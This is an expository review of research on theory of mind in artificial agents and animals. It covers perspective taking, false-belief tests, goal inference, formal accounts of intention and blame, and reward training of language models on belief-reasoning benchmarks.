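Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a subordinate agent on a simplified version of the contest. It earned 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant couldn't see, lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant could see, and lost 0.1 at every step. The dominant had a 180-degree field of view and there were no obstacles. If $f$ is the food's position, $d$ the dominant's position and $o$ the direction the dominant faces, the dominant saw the food roughly when

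$$(f-d)\cdot o \ \ge\ 0,$$

which just means that the food wasn't behind it. The agent had to combine these three facts, remember the result while moving about, and find its way to the food.

Labash and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the world to an agent. In *egocentric* vision, everything appears relative to the agent's position and heading, so the scene rotates when the agent turns. In *allocentric* vision, the scene keeps a fixed orientation, like a map. Actions could also be egocentric (forward, left) or allocentric (north, west). Only the agent with egocentric vision and egocentric actions learned efficiently. It took the food in 93.38% of the cases where it should have, and left it alone in 99.3% of the cases where it should not have taken it. The first figure is more informative, since an agent that never ate would score 100% on the second.

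The paper gives the agent with allocentric vision and actions two conflicting scores for taking safe food, 78.49% and 32.59%. The lower score may belong to the agent with egocentric vision and allocentric actions, which otherwise has no score.

Allocentric vision did better than egocentric vision when the researchers used labels to train networks only to judge whether the dominant could see the food, reversing the order found with reward training. Accuracy passed 90% after four rounds of training with allocentric vision but reached only about 83% after 20 rounds with egocentric vision. The reward-trained agents with allocentric vision therefore probably had more trouble navigating than working out what the dominant could see. Navigation is easier for an agent with egocentric vision and actions, because it can simply move forward when food is ahead of it. So low reward doesn't show that an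 agent lacks information about what another can see.

High reward is also weak evidence that an agent represents what others see. Labash and colleagues tested the agents on every permitted starting arrangement, 26,400 of them for egocentric vision. Training lasted 20 million steps, in episodes of at most 100 steps, so an agent had already met each arrangement more than seven times on average. In three of the four agents, a linear probe could reliably decode whether the dominant saw the food, and it did so better from later layers than from the raw input. But in this task the agent is penalized for eating the food whenever the dominant sees it, so the probe may have found the agent's expectation of a penalty or its decision to stay away.

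The dominant also never moves or eats. The researchers could have replaced it with a lamp that lights half the room and made food in the light poisonous, without changing what the agent had to learn. Psychologists call knowing *what* another sees level 1 perspective taking, and knowing *how* it looks to them level 2. Labash and colleagues put their own agents at "level 0", because the agents needed thousands of episodes of practice on the kind of task that children and chimpanzees solve without training.

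### The missing test of false belief

Nothing in that gridworld depends on what the dominant saw earlier, so it can't test knowledge or false belief. A limited search for more recent work, from 2025 and 2026, found no study in which an agent trained only on reward had to track a false belief. In related work, designers built in part of this ability. *BeliefNest* (2025) includes false-belief tasks in the game Minecraft, but its agents are based on language models, and its simulator represents each agent's beliefs explicitly. Krebbers's bachelor's thesis, *How Theory of Mind outperforms associative learning*, compared a reward-trained negotiator with one that simulates its opponent. The simulating agent generally scored higher, but the designer had supplied the simulation, and the agent had to infer its opponent's goal rather than a belief.

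A suitable test would not be hard to design. Suppose the agent gains 1 for taking the food from behind screen B but loses 2 instead if its rival goes there too. An informed rival always goes to B, an uninformed one goes there half the time, and a misinformed one goes to A. The expected rewards for taking the food are −2 with the informed rival, $0.5\times 1-0.5\times 2=-0.5$ with the uninformed one, and 1 with the misinformed one. The agent should take the food only if its rival is misinformed.

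The memory theorems imply that an agent that does well in this contest must remember something that distinguishes a misinformed rival from an uninformed one. As with the partner who missed the onions being moved, this could be the rival's false belief or only a record of what the rival saw.

### Reading behaviour or reading minds

Animal researchers have struggled with this ambiguity for decades. A chimpanzee can observe only that its rival's eyes are open and that nothing blocks the line between them and a banana. It may infer from this that the rival sees the banana and will take it, or it may have learned directly that a rival with a clear line to food will take the food. Both explanations predict the same behaviour whenever the cue is familiar. Danón (2016) describes this as "the logical problem", the charge that current experiments can't distinguish mind-readers from behaviour-readers.

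*Chimpanzee minds* takes the objection further, arguing that attributing a theory of mind to chimpanzees adds no explanatory power or economy, and that more experiments of the same kind will not help. Andrews replies that the alternative experiment Povinelli and Vonk propose in that paper is open to their own criticism. She suggests giving animals opportunities to look for explanations when someone behaves oddly, rather than asking them to predict behaviour.

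In *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, Tomasello and Call (2006) object that behavioural rules look ad hoc, because each rule explains only a few results and there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experience needed to learn it. In the food contests, for example, the rule "avoid food the rival has faced" has to become "avoid food the rival has faced in its present place, unless a different rival has since arrived".

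Economy can also be a reason to expect a single intermediate state. If four cues can reveal that a rival has seen something, and the animal has five ways to respond, separate rules require $4\times5=20$ links. If every cue is linked to one internal state, and that state to every response, the animal needs only $4+5=9$. I find this a good argument that a flexible animal has such a state. But the state might stand for "the rival has had a clear line to the food" and include nothing about what seeing is.

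The reply about missing experience doesn't apply to the gridworld agent, because its complete training history is known. That history consisted of eating food while the dominant was watching and being penalised for it, which is exactly the experience needed to learn a behavioural rule.

### Jays, stress and apparent mind-reading

Scrub-jays bury food and often move it later if another bird was watching, as if they realise that the onlooker knows where it is. *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* (van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) reproduced this behaviour in a simulated bird that couldn't represent other minds and didn't remember whether another bird had watched it.

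The simulated bird hides and moves more food when stressed, and onlookers cause stress, especially dominant ones. A watched bird therefore moves its worms around while hiding them, and ends up remembering many sites that are now empty. Hours later, alone, it searches those sites and finds no food, which causes more stress, so it moves more worms.

One learned rule, to hide food away from others, also explained why the bird later moved a larger share of the worms it had hidden near an onlooker. The rule left fewer worms in the tray near the onlooker, so more searches there failed. The researchers had adjusted three settings to match the real birds, which weakens the evidence a little, but the same settings reproduced the effects of an onlooker's presence, rank and distance.

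van der Vaart and colleagues made four predictions, including that any source of stress should lead to more re-hiding. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested this one with eight real birds. The birds hid marked peanuts in one tray twice, once while watched and once in private. Later, alone, they retrieved a higher proportion of the peanuts they had hidden while watched. Stress from failed searches can't easily explain this, because both sets of peanuts were in the same tray.

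In a second experiment, the researchers secretly emptied a tray where the birds had hidden an average of about 14 peanuts. This should have been very stressful, but the birds hid no more food afterwards than they did after searching a tray where they had never hidden any. However, they were hiding new peanuts rather than moving old ones, and jays may treat these differently even though the stress model does not. The model also requires watched birds to move their food more during the first session, and the study couldn't rule this out.

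The stress explanation looks doubtful after these results. But they don't show that jays read minds, because a jay could follow the rule "move whatever you hid while another bird was present". The simulation is still a useful warning, since few people would have guessed that stress and bad memory could produce behaviour that looks so cunning.

### Cues with no history

*An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes a test that the psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested for separating the two accounts. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles in different colours, one transparent and one opaque, and then meets other chimpanzees wearing them. It has never seen how anyone behaves in either pair, so it has no behavioural rule to apply. If it treats the wearers differently, it must be using its own experience of what the goggles do.

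*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, 2016) adapted this idea with peepholes. Ravens hid food faster, and returned less often to improve their hiding places, when another raven could watch through a window. They then learned that they could see into the room through a peephole. In the critical trials, the window was covered, one peephole was open, and a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven, so no bird was present to give behavioural cues. Bugnyar concluded that ravens attribute sight to competitors they can't see. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result, so animals don't pass tests of this kind automatically.

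In a study of great apes, some apes learned that a new barrier was see-through up close, while others learned that it was opaque. It looked the same to both groups from a distance. The apes then watched a video of a false-belief test, in which an actor saw someone hide an object and went behind the barrier before the object was moved and taken away. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked towards the old hiding place in anticipation. Both groups had seen the actor do the same thing, so a rule about the actor's behaviour can't explain the difference. Kyoto University's *Apes are shown to rely on self-experience to anticipate others' actions* (2019) reports that the researchers still planned to test further explanations that don't involve mental states.

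Apes have also passed a looking test without the barrier, as Bugnyar (2017) discusses in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) reports that apes passed a test based on what they do rather than where they look. The earlier conclusion that chimpanzees don't track beliefs may therefore have been too pessimistic.

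### Shortcuts in trained networks

Aru and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the gridworld, later criticised it in similar terms. The agent could succeed by combining the dominant's position and orientation with the food's position, without representing what the dominant perceives. They also list possible *shortcuts*, decision rules simpler than the ones researchers had in mind, for other well-known tests. The network of Rabinowitz and colleagues could have used distances between objects, and agents in repeated games could copy their opponent's last move. Aru and colleagues say only that these agents *might* have used such rules. Language models have the same problem. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that shortcuts alone gave up to 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks.

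Aru and colleagues argue that a harder task doesn't necessarily help, because the agent is trained only to get reward and even a complicated game has regularities it can exploit. They recommend using probes to find the part of the network that seems to encode the other agent's view, then removing it. If the agent still succeeds, it was probably using a shortcut or didn't need that part. In the gridworld, though, removing this information would ruin performance whether it represented what the other agent sees or only the expected penalty, so the task has to change too.

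Aru and colleagues also recommend training agents in open-ended environments instead of on a single task, since children are not thought to acquire a theory of mind by practising the Sally-Anne test. One example is XLand, a large collection of multi-agent tasks that range from fully cooperative to fully competitive. Agents trained there learn complex strategies, but Aru and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unknown whether these include a theory of mind. An agent that succeeds across many tasks is less likely to be relying on memorised routines, but it could still be using a rule about where others are facing, which would also work in many tasks.

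Aru and colleagues doubt that rich experience would be enough for an agent to develop a theory of mind. Human infants come with biases towards faces, eyes and speech, and deaf children whose parents don't sign fluently develop a theory of mind much later than others. Aru and colleagues also saw no evidence that an understanding of false belief can develop without language. The results with apes count against this, at least for the simple kind of belief tracking measured by where an animal looks. Some psychologists distinguish that automatic ability from a more flexible one that develops later in childhood. But apes also inherit biases from evolution, so their success doesn't show that reward alone could produce even the simple kind.

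A version of the goggles test would be easier to control with artificial agents than with apes. Suppose the gridworld contains panels that are transparent in some episodes and opaque in others but look the same from the front. The agent first goes behind a panel and learns whether it can see through. Then a dominant appears behind the panel, facing the food, a situation that never occurred in training. An agent that relies on the dominant's position and orientation will avoid the food either way, while one that uses its own experience to infer what the dominant can see will avoid it only if the panel is transparent.

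I expect the agent of Labash and colleagues to fail, since its reward never depended on connecting its own view with the dominant's. Researchers could add training episodes with dominants behind panels, but the agent might then learn only that a dominant is harmless behind a panel the agent itself couldn't see through. A stronger test would use new kinds of barrier, such as curtains or smoke. If the agent still used its own view to judge the dominant's, its rule would differ very little from tracking what the dominant sees.

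## How agents infer goals, and what attributing intent requires

Suppose the cook's partner leaves the stove and steps towards the onions and away from the plates. *Goal inference* means working out from such behaviour which of the two the partner wants. *Intent attribution* means judging whether an agent meant to cause a particular outcome. If the partner leaves a cupboard door open on its way and traps the cook in a corner, the cook may know that the partner wanted onions, but not whether it meant to trap anyone.

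### From actions to goals

Bayes's rule gives the standard method for inferring a goal:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})\ \propto\ P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal}).$$

Suppose onions and plates are equally likely at first, and that at each step the partner moves right with probability 0.8 if it wants onions and 0.3 if it wants plates. After one step to the right, the probability that it wants onions is

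$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}\approx0.73,$$

and after two it is $0.64/(0.64+0.09)\approx0.88$.

These figures depend on how well the partner pursues its goals. If it moves right 55% of the time when it wants onions and 45% of the time when it wants plates, the same two steps raise the probability that it wants onions only to 0.60. An agent that infers goals therefore needs a model of how goals lead to actions, as well as a model of the kitchen.

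More observation doesn't help if both goals lead to the same behaviour. If the onions and plates were on the same shelf, every step would be equally likely under either goal, and the probability would stay at 0.5 however long the cook watched. Ward and colleagues discuss a case from CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent whose goal was to get the coin would have behaved the same as one whose goal was to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent still went to the end instead of to the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places went to the coin.

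### Where the other agents end up

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) looked for information about partners' goals inside agents trained on reward. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. They shared a reward that was higher the closer each landmark was to its nearest agent, so they had to divide the landmarks among themselves. The researchers then trained linear probes on one agent's internal activity to predict which landmark another agent would cover at the end of the episode.

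Probes on the network's first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and their accuracy rose during the episode. Probes on the raw observations or the second layer were less accurate, and probes on the agent's actions were no better than chance. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents learned to model each other's intentions, because information about those intentions was more explicit in the first layer than in the observations.

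"Intentions" seems too strong a word for this. Nobody assigned the agents individual landmarks, so the labels record where a partner ended up, which depended partly on where the others went. An agent that has settled on its own landmark can rule that one out for its partners. Whenever the three agents cover all three landmarks, guessing at random between the other two would be right half the time.

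The agents also had no memory and observed their partners' positions but not their velocities, so they could not see which way a partner was moving. The probes beat chance even at the first step, before any partner had done anything to reveal a goal. An agent that expected each partner to go to the nearest landmark might produce similar results. Working out which landmark is nearest takes a nonlinear calculation, which could explain why linear probes did better on the hidden layer than on the observations. Even an untrained hidden layer might make this information easier to decode, but the study includes neither that comparison nor a causal intervention.

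Another experiment showed how little some of these agents adapted to their partners. Under the standard training method, each agent developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, an agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three. The researchers paired this agent with two simple agents that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. The team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when the free one was the trained agent's favourite, but in 5% or 2% when it was one of the others.

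These agents behaved as if they were almost certain in advance where their partners would go. In the kitchen example, if the cook started with a 1% probability for onions, two steps to the right would raise it to only 7%. Matiisen and colleagues reduced this near-certainty by shuffling the order in which the agents appeared in each other's observations, so that no agent could rely on a particular partner's habits. They used the shuffled agents for the main probe results because a probe on the original agents could often score well by giving the same answer every time.

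### Learning a hidden goal by helping

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) had two agents, a principal and an assistant, move around a five-by-five grid containing ten objects of two kinds. Only the principal knew which kind to collect. Both agents gained 1 when either collected an object of the right kind and lost 1 when either collected one of the wrong kind. They did not receive the rewards until the episode ended, so during the episode the assistant could learn the goal only by watching the principal.

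In one version the principal could move freely, and in the other each of its moves cost both agents 0.4. These are the average rewards from ten training runs, each tested on 100 new tasks:

| Team | Total, free movement | Assistant's share | Total, costly movement | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | – |
| Assistant without memory | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
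| Assistant with memory | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 4.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The assistant with memory performed almost as well as one that knew the goal from the start. When movement was penalized, it did most of the collecting, and it could learn even when the principal stayed still. In *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019), the informed agent gave the same kind of signal by collecting the first object to appear if it was good and otherwise staying still. With a helper that could interpret this signal, the informed agent's average number of actions per episode fell from 29.48 to 3.98, while the average reward rose from 5.99 to 9.29. Under this convention, staying still is strong evidence that the object is bad, because it is very likely if the object is bad and very unlikely if it is good.

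The assistants also learned to look for information. When each agent could see only one square around itself, the assistant followed the principal until one of its moves revealed the goal, then went to collect objects. In another experiment, the assistant was told the goal only half the time. When it didn't know the goal, it moved to where the principal could see it, and the principal then stepped towards the object only if it was worth collecting. Woodward and colleagues describe this as asking and answering a question. But the agents had trained on all eight possible tasks, so they may have memorised what to do.

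In the last experiment, ten people took the principal's place. They scored 4.2 on average with an assistant and 3.8 alone, while an assistant and its original artificial partner scored 4.6. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant always collected the wrong kind of object. In the remaining games, the teams with people did as well as the artificial pairs. So the assistants could work with people but sometimes misjudged their goals, probably because each assistant had learned to infer goals from the behaviour of just one partner.

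This is good behavioural evidence that reward can teach an agent to find out what its principal wants. But there were only two possible goals, and the researchers didn't examine the assistants' memories. An assistant could do well by collecting whatever kind of object its principal collects, with a separate rule for when the principal stays still. To test this, researchers could put a wall between the principal and the object it wants. An assistant that infers goals could learn from the principal's failed attempts to reach the object, but one that copies completed collections could not.

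An agent can learn another agent's goal much faster if the two share a convention. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves this for a repeated problem in which a person has changing preferences and an assistant must infer them from the person's actions. The pair's total shortfall over $T$ rounds, measured against about 63% of the best possible performance, grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If they agree beforehand on a code that links the person's actions to what the assistant should do, it grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is about 1,000 with the code and 32,000 without it. These results are for specially designed algorithms, so they don't show that ordinary reward training would do as well.

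### Probing for an assigned goal

In a 2026 blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao adapted the Sokoban methods of Bush and colleagues to agents with assigned goals. Two agents started at the bottom of a nine-by-seven grid and had to pass through corridors to reach separate goals at the top. Neither had access to the other's goal, and both lost reward if they collided in a corridor. Cao trained a probe to identify one agent's corridor from the other's memory. The probe's F1 score, averaged over the three corridors, rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance level, to 0.903 by step five.

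The goals here are real, which avoids the main problem with the landmark study's labels. But the grid is only seven squares high, so by step five the partner has probably entered its corridor or is about to. A probe given only the partner's current position might do just as well. Cao doesn't report that comparison or a probe on an untrained network. The two agents also shared one set of network weights. Cao considers this a serious confound, because the probe may be detecting something the agents have in common rather than an inference from observation.

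Cao then tried to change the agent's behaviour by adding the probe's direction for a given corridor to its memory. This slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next action, but not its route. Only the right-hand corridor's direction had a bigger effect than a random direction, at 1.35 times the size. Cao thinks the probe probably found a direction that predicts the partner's corridor but that the policy doesn't use. The agent may also have had little use for the information. It already had its own goal, so its partner's mattered only if the two were likely to meet. A better measure may have been whether the agent waited at the entrance.

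Cao's attempt to extend this work to Overcooked failed. Cao used ready-made agents whose networks compressed the whole kitchen into 64 numbers, with no map of its squares. Adding a direction associated with dishes lowered the team's score by 20 points, but Cao could not tell why. The failure did not come from a probe looking for partners' goals and finding none, so it is better evidence of how hard these networks are to interpret than of what Overcooked agents know. The gridworld result is suggestive, but the assistants' behaviour is much better evidence of goal inference than either probe study.

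### What it means to intend an outcome

Ward and colleagues define intention in terms of an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows, $\hat\pi$ one it could have followed instead, and $U$ the total value of the results to the agent. The main condition for intending an outcome is

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[U]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[U\text{ with the outcome fixed as it would be under }\pi\big].$$

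In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance payment is worth 10 to him, the fire costs him 2, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is worth 8. If he were going to get the payment anyway, he would leave the garage alone, since that would be worth 10, so he intends to get the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still burn the garage, since leaving it alone would be worth nothing, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

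If both outcomes were guaranteed, Bob would again have no reason to start the fire. The definition requires the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee removes his reason to act, so that the car does not count as intended on those grounds. This set can still contain several outcomes. Someone might give to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, when none of these reasons alone would have been enough.

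The definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent includes side effects that are almost certain, so a person who blows up a plane for the insurance would also intend the passengers' deaths. Bob intends to destroy Alice's car only in the indirect sense. Both senses are legitimate, so anyone who claims that an agent can recognise intent should specify which one they mean.

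*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a similar idea, which is roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. The paper also requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible, and Ward and colleagues object to this requirement. Suppose an app shows addictive videos to keep people watching, but gets its highest score when someone falls asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 definition, the app would intend people to "watch" only by falling asleep, even though it can't make them fall asleep. Ward and colleagues avoid this result by defining intention so that agents can intend only outcomes they believe they can affect.

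Beliefs also matter when someone causes the outcome they want by accident. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him this way. A cook that could infer its partner's goals but not its partner's beliefs would misjudge cases like this.

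Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test of intent that doesn't require access to an agent's beliefs. A researcher guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent behaves differently. When researchers placed the coin in front of the standard CoinRun agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The agent trained with coins in varied places no longer headed for the end, so it did intend to get the coin. This test agrees with the definition based on beliefs if the agent responds optimally to every possible change and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. If a cook's partner keeps leaving plates in the doorway, the cook could run a similar test by blocking the doorway and seeing whether the partner still brings a plate.

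The behavioural test can also apply to an agent that only reacts to each situation. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that psychological and legal ideas of intent don't exclude such agents, as long as we consider the whole policy and the environment in which the agent learned it. This argument seems reasonable for direct intent, since a habit can exist because of the outcome it brings about. It is harder to apply to Louis, because his case depends on what he believed at the moment of the accident.

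### Responsibility and blame

An agent can be responsible for an outcome that it didn't intend. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility by how close the outcome came to depending on the agent's action. If at least $k$ other things would have had to be different before the action became decisive, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

An action that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive and has a degree of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to change sides before any one vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that these degrees don't behave like probabilities; they add up to 6 in the first election and 11/6 in the second. According to *Causality and Responsibility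 for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people divide responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but none knows who has which. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have none, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

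Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure *blameworthiness* differently. They compare how likely the bad outcome was under the agent's action $a$ with how likely it would have been under an alternative $a'$, and then allow for the cost of the alternative:

$$\max\big(0,\;P(\text{outcome}\mid a)-P(\text{outcome}\mid a')\big)\times\frac{N-\max\big(0,\;c(a')-c(a)\big)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of an action to the agent, and a larger $N$ gives cost less weight. If there are several alternatives, blameworthiness is the highest value that any of them gives. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it would reduce the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2 but would not help the other five. If pulling the lever has no cost, someone who does nothing has a blameworthiness of zero for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. If it has a cost of 5 and $N$ is 10, blameworthiness for the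 sixth death falls to 0.4.

### Would the other action have worked?

Some of these judgments need information that the kind of world model in the theorem doesn't contain. Suppose a hob has two igniters, each of which lights the flame half the time, and the partner must press one. In one kitchen, both igniters depend on the same unreliable gas supply, so either both would work or both would fail. In another, a hidden switch connects exactly one of them. The gas or the switch is reset at random before every press.

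| | Shared gas supply | Hidden switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the left igniter works | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the right igniter works | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| If the left one failed, would the right one have worked? | No | Yes |

Nayebi uses an example of this form to prove that even exact transition probabilities don't generally determine counterfactuals, or what would have happened otherwise. Even if the cook watches thousands of presses in either kitchen, a random half will succeed. Any policy therefore earns the same average reward in both kitchens, so the cook can't learn which answer is right from being rewarded for lighting the flame. This helps to explain why Richens and colleagues say that reasoning about intent needs additional structural assumptions.

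The problem goes away if the result of every action is certain, because the transition table then shows what each alternative would have done. It also goes away if the hidden condition lasts long enough for the cook to try the other igniter. The cook can then learn how the two igniters are related and use its memory of the first press to predict the result of the second. Seeing the gas gauge or the switch would also help.

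Reliable actions help only partly. If each igniter works 90% of the time, both must work together at least 80% of the time. So if the left one succeeds, the chance that the right one would have worked too is at least $0.8/0.9\approx89\%$. But if the left one fails, which is when people are most likely to ask about the right one, the chance that the right one would have worked could be anything from 0 to 100%.

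The accounts of responsibility and intent differ in how much this matters. Suppose that each igniter again works half the time, and the partner presses the left one and the hob stays cold. The partner knows which kind of kitchen it is in, but not whether the gas is on or where the switch is set:

| Judgment about the cold hob | Shared gas supply | Hidden switch |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 0 | 1 |
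| Degree of blame | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blameworthiness, with equal costs | 0 | 0 |
| Did the partner press left in order to keep the hob cold? | No | No |

Responsibility depends directly on what the right igniter would have done, and so does blame, because it is an average of possible degrees of responsibility. In the kitchen with the switch, the left igniter has a one-half chance of failing when the right one would have worked, so the degree of blame is 0.5. Calculating blameworthiness requires only the probability of each outcome under each action, so a transition model is enough when costs are equal. Wanting to keep the hob cold would also have given the partner no reason to choose the left igniter, since the right one was equally likely to fail.

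Intention is more complicated when one action is better than the other. Suppose the left igniter works on eight days out of ten and the right one on five, and the partner presses the left one because it wants a flame. The probabilities and the partner's goal are enough to explain that choice. But Ward and colleagues do not count an agent as intentionally causing an outcome on occasions when it would have happened whatever the agent did. If the right igniter works only on days when the left one does, the partner intentionally causes the flame on three of the eight days, because on the other five the right igniter would have lit it too.

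Intent here depends on how the partner believes the igniters are connected, so the cook would have to infer a belief about a counterfactual. The problem is easier if the partner could also have pressed nothing. It would then intentionally cause the flame on all eight days, because there would have been no flame without a press, which the cook could know from the transition model alone.

A cook deciding whom to work with tomorrow needs to predict what each partner will do, and knowing their goals can help. It has little use for knowing whether the other igniter would have worked today. Task reward therefore gives it a reason to infer goals, but usually not to assign responsibility correctly. That could change if its partners cared about being blamed fairly. A partner that had seen the gas gauge might refuse to help a cook that blamed it for the cold hob, and the cook would then make less soup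 because it was wrong about whether the other igniter would have worked.

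## What reward training adds to language models

The text a language model learns from before reward training may include theory-of-mind tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the criticism that GPT-4's training data probably included the theory-of-mind questions later used to test it, so the model may have memorised their wording. Models such as GPT-4 could pass a second-order Sally-Anne test, which asks what one character thinks another believes, but they sometimes failed reworded versions.

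A model's correct answer after reward training could come from what it learned from text, what it learned from reward, or knowledge from text that reward made easier to use. Comparing the same model before and after reward training helps separate these sources, if the test questions were not used in training. Researchers also need to control for step-by-step reasoning, which may improve a model's answers on its own.

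### Rewarding correct answers about beliefs

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, made this comparison with a small model of 7 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions. FANToM covers conversations that people join and leave, Hi-ToM covers characters who move objects between rooms, and ExploreToM covers false beliefs in deliberately difficult stories. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for setting out its reasoning in the required format. They trained a separate copy of the model on each of the seven possible combinations of the sets. They then tested all seven on OpenToM, which none had trained on, and on a new kind of question about FANToM conversations that requires a list of everyone who knows a given piece of information.

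| Test | Before training | Before training, prompted to reason | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | 20.5% | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| Hi-ToM | 40.6% | 44.4% | 82.9% |
| ExploreToM | 60.5% | 57.5% | 85.1% |
| OpenToM (held out) | 55.3% | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% |
| FANToM lists (held out) | 29.6% | 43.0% | 40.9–45.9% |

The last column gives the result for the model trained on that set alone in the first three rows, and the range for all seven models in the last two. The models made very large gains on the tests they were trained on and almost no gains on the others. On the list questions, the best trained model scored 16 points higher than the original model's ordinary answers, but a prompt to reason step by step had already produced 13 of those points, which is why the control matters.

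The results on Hi-ToM are stranger. A model trained on questions about one, two or three nested beliefs did best on questions about four, which it had never seen. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, provide a likely explanation. Consider the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move, and know that the others did, that one event is enough to answer it. You and colleagues therefore count how many different events someone needs to work out what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on down the chain. Only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions they checked in Hi-ToM needed four. They also counted how often the correct answer was simply the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question:

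| Nested beliefs | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training on one to three | Average number of events needed | Answer matches real location or shorter question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 73.3% | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 77.5% | 1.40 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 86.7% | 1.68 | 79.2% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 94.2% | 2.07 | 85.0% |

After training, accuracy rises with the share of questions that have such a coincidence. This doesn't prove that the model used the coincidence, but Zhong and colleagues found a single rule, based on where the object was when one of the characters left, that answers almost all the third- and fourth-order questions. When Sarangi and Salam trained a model only on fourth-order questions, its accuracy on first-order questions fell from 65.8% to 35.0%. Someone who understood four nested beliefs should have no trouble with one, so the drop looks very much like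 a sign of pattern matching.

### A study that found some transfer

Zhong and colleagues trained a model of the same size and family but reached a more optimistic conclusion. They first searched eight sets of questions for shortcuts and kept the four that seemed free of them, including OpenToM. Then they compared reward training with supervised training, which adjusts a model to reproduce the correct answers. Supervised training is a useful control because both methods give the model the same information about which answers are right.

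On OpenToM, accuracy was 46.4% before training, 83.1% after supervised training and 89.1% after reward training, so most of the gain didn't depend on reward. The gap between the two methods was larger when models trained only on first-order questions were tested on second-order ones. Accuracy there rose from 45.7% to 65.3% with supervised training and to 74.3% with reward training. In another test, small edits reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". The supervised model lost 17 points and the reward-trained model lost 8.

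The evidence is weaker for entirely new sets of questions. After reward training on OpenToM, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 71.0% on ExploreToM and from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a set based on conversations. But Zhong and colleagues list ExploreToM as prone to shortcuts, so the main evidence is the 2.9-point gain on ToMATO. Sarangi and Salam reached a different conclusion from a gain of similar size. Their best model scored 2.6 points higher on OpenToM than the original model with a reasoning prompt, which they counted as no significant improvement.

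The studies also agree that bad training data can hurt performance. When Zhong and colleagues used reward to train their model on ExploreToM, its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. In their study, reward training had its clearest advantage over supervised training, which lowered accuracy on ToMATO by almost 11 points. So with carefully chosen questions, reward training seems to produce a somewhat more general skill than supervised training, at least in small models.

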